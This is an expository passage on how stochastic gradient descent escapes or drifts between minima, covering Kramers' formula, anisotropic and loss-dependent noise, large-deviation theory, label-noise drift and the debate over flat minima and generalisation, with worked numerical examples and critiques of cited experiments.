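Consider one parameter and uniform noise with temperature T. The risk has a minimum at a with curvature λ_a, and a barrier at b, where the curvature is −λ_b. The barrier is ΔL = L(b) − L(a) high. To find the average time τ until θ crosses it, write the probability current as

J = −T exp(−L/T) · d/dθ [exp(L/T) p]

If crossings are rare, J is nearly the same everywhere between a and the far side of the barrier, where p is close to 0. Dividing by exp(−L/T) and integrating over this stretch gives

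J ∫ exp(L/T) dθ = T p(a) exp(L(a)/T)

The integral comes almost entirely from the top of the barrier and is about exp(L(b)/T) √(2πT/λ_b). The total probability in the valley is about p(a) √(2πT/λ_a). Dividing it by J gives Kramers' formula:

τ ≈ (2π/√(λ_a λ_b)) exp(ΔL/T)

For ΔL = 0.1 and T = 0.01, the exponential is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If both curvatures are 1, the crossing takes 138,000 units of time on average, or 1.4 million steps at η = 0.1. Halving T to 0.005 changes the exponential to e²⁰, which multiplies the crossing time by about 22,000. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate would halve T in this way, but halving the learning rate would also double the number of steps per unit of time, so SGD would need 44,000 times as many steps.

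Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the version for many parameters:

τ ≈ (2π/λ_b) √(|det H(b)|/det H(a)) exp(ΔL/T)

Here b is the lowest pass out of the valley, and −λ_b is the only negative curvature there. Mathematicians did not fully prove the formula until 2004. In the limit of small T, the waiting time has an exponential distribution, so a particle's chance of leaving soon does not depend on how long it has been in the valley.

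Flatness enters this formula through det H(a). If one valley has four times the curvature of another in each of ten directions, and the passes are alike, θ leaves the sharper valley √(4¹⁰) = 1,024 times sooner. A Gibbs distribution has the same preference for volume. This preference is a power of the curvature that grows with the number of directions, so it can be large even though researchers often call it weak for being only a power. If a valley is just 1% sharper in each of 1,000 directions, θ leaves it 145 times sooner.

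### Noise that is stronger in sharp directions

If the diffusion coefficient D varies with θ, the same calculation gives

τ ≈ (2π/√(λ_a λ_b)) √(D(b)/D(a)) exp(∫ L′/D dθ)

where the integral runs from a to b. Each bit of the climb now counts in proportion to 1/D, so what matters is how noisy the slopes of the barrier are.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, assume that the noise covariance equals the Hessian, with absolute values for negative curvatures. D is then ηλ_a/(2B) near the minimum and ηλ_b/(2B) near the pass. If θ makes a fraction s of the climb under the first value and the rest under the second, the exponent is

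(2BΔL/η) · (s/λ_a + (1 − s)/λ_b)

Suppose ΔL = 0.1, η/(2B) = 0.01, s = ½ and λ_b = 1. Raising λ_a from 1 to 4 lowers the exponent from 10 to 6.25, which shortens the waiting time by a factor of 43. Under uniform noise the factor would be 2. Because of this difference, Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD exponentially favours flat minima. However, only the curvature along the escape path appears in the exponent, so sharpness in other directions does not make the particle escape any sooner.

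They tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function with several minima and on small fully connected networks, repeating each escape 100 times. As predicted, the logarithm of the waiting time grew linearly with the batch size, with 1/η and with 1/k, where k is the factor by which they increased the sharpness.

The test of sharpness adds less than it seems to. To change the sharpness, Xie and colleagues multiplied every parameter by √k inside the loss, replacing f(θ) with f(√k θ). Let φ = √k θ. The SGD update is then

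φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − ηk ∇f(φₖ)

With the minibatch gradient in place of ∇f, and subscripts for steps, the update is ordinary SGD on the original loss with a learning rate of ηk. The runs with different sharpness therefore repeat the runs with different learning rates, and would give the same result whatever the shape of the minibatch noise. A direct test would need a sharp and a flat valley in the same landscape.

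The assumption that C equals H also fails when the loss is multiplied by a constant r, because C and H scale differently with the loss. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that the escape rate of Xie and colleagues, which relies on this assumption, doesn't change with r. But SGD on the loss rL with learning rate η is identical to SGD on L with learning rate rη, so it should escape sooner when r > 1. The paper also calculates an escape rate for discrete steps. Finite steps widen the fluctuations in sharp directions, and in the paper's simulations the continuous formula underestimated the escape rate, while the discrete one was correct up to a constant factor.

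### Experiments with differently shaped noise

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did compare different kinds of noise in the same landscape. They start at a minimum and calculate how fast the average loss rises. Over a short time t, the rise is approximately

t · tr(HD)

The trace weights the noise variance in each direction by the curvature there. If a model has 10,000 parameters and the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and zero in the others, isotropic noise puts one ten-thousandth of its variance in the sharp direction. With the same total variance entirely in that direction, the loss would initially rise 10,000 times as fast.

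Zhu and colleagues call this rise the "escaping efficiency", but it measures only the initial increase in loss, not the probability of escaping the valley. In a quadratic valley, the average loss eventually levels off at ½ tr(D) above the minimum, however the noise is distributed across directions.

In their main experiment, they trained a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters on 1,200 images of clothing, 200 of which had random labels. They ran gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until it fitted every training label, and then continued from that point in several ways, all with a learning rate of 0.07. Whenever they added noise, its total variance matched that of the noise in SGD with a batch size of 20.

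| Second phase | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 66.2% |
| Isotropic noise | 66.2% |
| Noise with SGD's variance for each parameter, but no correlations | 66.4% |
| Noise in the 20 strongest directions of SGD's noise | 68.8% |
| Noise in the 20 sharpest directions, in proportion to curvature | 68.7% |
| Noise in the single sharpest direction | 68.9% |
| SGD | 68.8% |

The last four methods also reached flatter minima, as measured by the average rise in loss from adding a small random vector to the weights. Results were similar for larger VGG-11 networks on two other image datasets. Switching to SGD raised test accuracy from 67.0% to 73.1% on one dataset and from 83.0% to 85.7% on the other, whereas isotropic noise of equal total variance changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

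These results are good evidence that noise in the sharp directions matters. They also rule out the learning rate alone as the explanation, because gradient descent used the same learning rate as the other methods and stayed where it was. A large enough learning rate can drive a network out of a sharp minimum without any noise, since gradient descent cannot stay at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η.

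But Zhu and colleagues showed barrier crossing only in a toy problem with two parameters and two separate valleys, where runs with noise along the sharpest direction reached the flat valley most often. In the image experiments, the starting point already fitted all the training labels, and a network with 11,330 parameters and 1,200 training images usually has a continuous set of such points. The network could have moved along this set to a flatter part without crossing a barrier.

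### Noise that grows with the loss

The noise also tends to shrink with the loss. If D = κL along the escape path, with a constant κ, the exponent becomes

∫ L′/(κL) dθ = (1/κ) ln(L(b)/L(a))

so the waiting time is proportional to a power of the loss ratio, (L(b)/L(a))^(1/κ), apart from the square root in front. The height of the barrier in absolute terms no longer matters. Suppose 1/κ = 10 and the barrier is 0.1 high. If the loss at the minimum is 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the power is about 1,000. If the loss at the minimum is 0.01, the ratio is 11 and the power is 26 billion. With uniform noise, the two waiting times would have the same exponential factor.

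Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived this result for squared loss, where C ≈ 2L·H near a minimum and therefore κ = ηλ_a/B. They measure time with a clock that runs at a speed proportional to the current loss. On this clock, the noise has constant strength and the potential is ln L instead of L. For a minimum with n sharp directions, they find that the escape rate is proportional to

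(L(b)/L(a))^−(B/(ηλ_a) + 1 − n/2)

A larger curvature λ_a lowers the exponent, so sharp minima are again less stable. Doubling λ_a in the first example would reduce the factor from 1,000 to 32. The term n/2 appears because with more directions there are more ways to be high up in the valley. A minimum with n above 2(B/(ηλ_a) + 1) cannot hold the particle. As L(a) goes to zero, so does the escape rate, because there is no noise at an exact fit. SGD then stays at the minimum however sharp it is, provided the steps are small enough.

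A similar power law follows from the noise that Meng and colleagues measured around minima, with minibatch variance d + Γθ². In the earlier example with λ = 1, η = 0.1, d = 1 and Γ = 10, a barrier of height 0.5 contributes a factor of about 36 to the waiting time, compared with 22,000 for constant noise of variance d. (Their published exponent is again too low by 1.)

The experimental support is indirect. Mori and colleagues could not tell when a network crosses a barrier, so they measured how long the loss takes to exceed a chosen multiple of its minimum value. They tested linear regression, which has only one valley, and a network with ten hidden units that classifies digits as even or odd. In both cases the time grew as a power of the multiple. For the network, the exponents matched the theory with a curvature of 95.6, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and n = 9. They could estimate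 n only roughly, as about 10, and chose 9 because it fitted. The experiment confirms the theory's account of how the loss fluctuates within a valley, which the theory needs, but it does not show a network escaping from one.

### Rare events under discrete steps

All these formulas describe the Langevin equation, which can be accurate for averages and still be wrong about rare events.

Large deviation theory deals with rare events such as escape from a minimum. It assigns each path an action S such that the probability of following the path closely is roughly exp(−S/η). The quasi-potential of a point is the smallest action of any path from the minimum to that point. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) gives an example in which anisotropic noise leaves a minimum sooner than isotropic noise, and *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in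 non-stationary regime* (2021) derives mean exit times from the quasi-potential. Both papers still use continuous-time equations.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, extend the theory to discrete SGD. They calculate the cost of a path from the function ln E[exp(p·ε)], which contains all the moments of the gradient noise ε. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ²/B in every direction, a path θ(t) costs

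S = ∫ (B/(2σ²)) |dθ/dt + ∇L|² dt

A path that follows gradient flow downhill has zero action. The least-action path uphill is the same path in reverse, with dθ/dt = +∇L, and its action is 2BΔL/σ². Dividing by η gives ΔL/T, the same exponent as in Kramers' formula.

Non-Gaussian noise gives a different exponent. In the example with conflicting targets and B = 1, each gradient error is +1 or −1. The probability of climbing from 0 to θ = 0.8 scales roughly as exp(−S/η), where S is 0.64 for Gaussian noise but 0.89 for these ±1 errors. Reaching 0.8 is therefore about 12 times rarer for SGD than the Langevin equation predicts at η = 0.1, and about 150 times rarer at η = 0.05. For the ±1 errors, S becomes infinite at θ = 1, which SGD cannot pass. Reducing the learning rate makes the Langevin equation more accurate for averages but increases its relative error for escape rates.

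Azizian and colleagues also derive the share of time SGD spends in each valley in the long run. With two valleys, let S₁ be the effective barrier to leaving the first for the second and S₂ the effective barrier to returning. The ratio of the time in the first valley to that in the second is roughly exp((S₁ − S₂)/η). SGD does not always spend more time in the lower minimum. Suppose the first valley is 0.1 deep, measured from the pass, and has a minibatch noise variance of 2, while the second is 0.08 deep with a variance of 1. Then S₁ = 0.1 and S₂ = 0.16, and at η = 0.01 SGD spends about 400 times as long in the shallower valley. With uniform Gaussian noise, the effective barriers depend only on the loss, and flatness affects only the factors multiplying the exponential, which this theory does not determine. For noise like that of Mori and colleagues, the effective barrier to leaving a valley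 is at least proportional to the logarithm of the loss ratio, divided by the curvature.

SGD can take very long to reach the global minimum. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average number of steps grows as exp(E/η), and shows how to calculate E from the costs of the transitions. In one example, the function has three minima in a row and SGD starts at the middle one. The global minimum is on one side, and on the other is a minimum that is also lower than the middle one. Some runs fall into this other minimum first and take so long to get out that they determine the average. In 500 runs at each learning rate, the logarithm of the average time rose linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope.

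Both papers assume that there is noise in every direction at every point, which large networks do not have.

### Minima that form a connected set

Large networks may not have separate valleys for SGD to jump between. Huang and Deng review work on "mode connectivity", which found that curved paths of nearly constant, low loss join minima from independent training runs. The loss is high on the straight line between two such minima, so they look separate if one checks only that line. They also cite a proof by Nguyen that in networks with enough parameters and piecewise-linear activation functions, the set of points with loss below any given value is connected. If ΔL is zero along some path, Kramers' formula does not give the time the move takes. The move then depends on whether anything pushes θ along the path.

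The simplest model of such a path has two parameters and the risk

L = ½h(x)y²

Every point with y = 0 is a minimum. The curvature across the valley is h(x), which varies along its length. On the valley floor there is no slope in the x direction, so gradient descent stops wherever it arrives. (The finite-step term (η/4)|∇L|² in the modified potential is zero there too.)

Noise in y changes this. Whenever y differs from 0, the force along x is −½h′(x)y². It has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so it does not average out. If y fluctuates much faster than x moves, one can replace y² with its average ⟨y²⟩:

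average force = −½h′(x)⟨y²⟩

The force points towards smaller h, where the valley is flatter. Its strength depends on the kind of noise, through the steady variance ⟨y²⟩ = D_y/h:

| Noise across the valley | ⟨y²⟩ | Average force along x | Effective potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant D_y | D_y/h | −D_y h′/(2h) | ½D_y ln h |
| Proportional to curvature, C = ch | ηc/(2B) | −ηch′/(4B) | (ηc/(4B)) h |
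| Vanishing at zero loss | 0 | 0 | none |

For example, if h = 1 + x² and D_y = 0.01, the force moves x from 1 to 0.1 in about 280 units of time, or 2,800 steps at η = 0.1. Along the way, x crosses no barrier, and y typically stays within about 0.1 of the valley floor.

The outcome depends strongly on whether there is also noise along the valley. If the noise is isotropic, random motion in x competes with the force, and the long-run density of x is proportional to 1/√h. A point where h = 4 is then half as likely as one where h = 1. SGD has little noise in flat directions, so even a weak force can carry x to the flattest point. Anisotropic noise favours flat minima here for a different reason than in barrier crossing, and this mechanism could equally explain the image experiments of Zhu and colleagues.

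In the last case, the noise variance is proportional to the loss. Any initial displacement y₀ dies out, and so does the force. Over the whole decay, x moves on average by about

−(h′/(4h)) y₀² / (1 − ηh/(2B))

Gradient flow alone would move it by the first factor, and with ηh/B = 0.1 the noise adds only 5% to that. Ordinary SGD with squared loss therefore stops drifting towards flatter minima once it has fitted all the training data. The drift can continue only if the noise does not vanish at the minimum.

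### Label noise

One way to keep the noise alive is to add a fresh random error of variance σ² to the label each time SGD uses an example. With squared loss, these errors keep the average loss at σ²/2 even where the network fits the original labels exactly, so the earlier formula C ≈ 2L·H gives C = σ²H. This is the second case in the table, and summing over all directions across the valley gives the effective potential

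(ησ²/(4B)) tr H

Guy Blanc and colleagues showed in 2020 that label noise produces a drift of this kind. Alex Damian and colleagues proved in 2021 that SGD with label noise approaches stationary points of a loss with an added flatness term. For finite step sizes, this term is the sum of −(σ²/(2B)) ln(1 − ηλ/2) over the curvatures λ. It reduces to the potential above when ηλ is small. Substituting the exact variance of discrete SGD into the average force gives the same term.

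The drift is slow. Its speed is proportional to η, and a unit of time takes 1/η steps, so moving a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². The usual approximation theorems cover only about 1/η steps, so they miss this motion. In 2021, Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora derived equations for the longer time scale that apply to general noise as well as label noise.

A model with two weights shows the drift exactly. Let the prediction be ab and the target 1, with label errors of +σ or −σ. The minima are the points where ab = 1, and the curvature across this valley is a² + b². If r is the error of the prediction against the noisy label, an SGD step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives

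a² − b² → (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

The difference between the squared weights shrinks at every step in which r is not zero. Without label noise, r soon goes to zero and the shrinking stops. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and starting weights a = 2 and b = 0.5, the difference halves in about 7,000 steps, and the curvature falls from 4.25 towards 2, its lowest value in the valley.

### Whether a flatter minimum predicts better

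The drift in this example does not change the predictions or the test error, because every point in the valley has ab = 1 and computes the same function. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this objection to flatness in 2017. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying the weights into a layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Huang and Deng note that such rescaling can make the curvature almost arbitrarily large. A flat minimum can therefore be rescaled into a sharp one with the same predictions, so comparing the curvatures of two networks means little unless the comparison allows for rescaling.

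In other models, the drift does change the function. One example is a linear model whose coefficients are squares, wᵢ = aᵢ², with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. The trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is 4Σaᵢ² = 4Σwᵢ, so among all solutions that fit the data, label noise favours one whose coefficients have a small sum. This usually means that many coefficients are zero. Flatness therefore improves predictions if the true coefficients are sparse, as in the problem that Li, Wang and Arora analyse, but can worsen predictions otherwise.

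Large learning rates complicate the evidence further. At η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only at minima with curvatures below 20. Minibatches lower this limit. If all examples share a minimum and the curvature of a single example has a standard deviation equal to its mean λ, the variance of θ shrinks only if ηλ < 2B/(B + 1), which at B = 1 means a curvature below 10. A minimum above the limit is unstable, so SGD can leave it without crossing a barrier or drifting slowly. An experiment that finds flatter minima at larger η cannot separate these causes unless it also varies the noise at a fixed learning rate. The causes can also work together. Corlouer and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and others that large learning rates can stop the loss from falling, and that the noise then pushes networks towards sparser solutions. In the valley model, this corresponds to large steps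 keeping y away from zero.

Corlouer and colleagues studied whether noise changes the path that training takes in deep linear networks. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the singular values of its teacher matrix one after another, from largest to smallest, and the loss stalls near a saddle before each. With two layers, gradient flow changes the amplitude w of a singular value s at the rate 2(s − w)w, which is almost zero at first. SGD learned the singular values in the same order but took longer to learn each one. Without label errors, the noise in their formula peaks at w = s/2 for two layers and at w = 0.6s for four, so it is strongest while the network is learning a singular value. The noise vanishes at w = 0, so it cannot push the network off the saddle as isotropic noise could. They also cite Wang and Jacot's result that isotropic noise can sometimes carry a network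 back from a solution of low rank to one of higher rank, while SGD noise cannot.

Most of the evidence that noise leads SGD to flat minima comes from networks that go through the same data many times. When every example is new, the noise may have much less effect on which minimum SGD reaches. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and others on convolutional networks and transformers trained on new examples only. Networks that started with high noise and then switched to low noise reached the same solution as networks that had low noise throughout.
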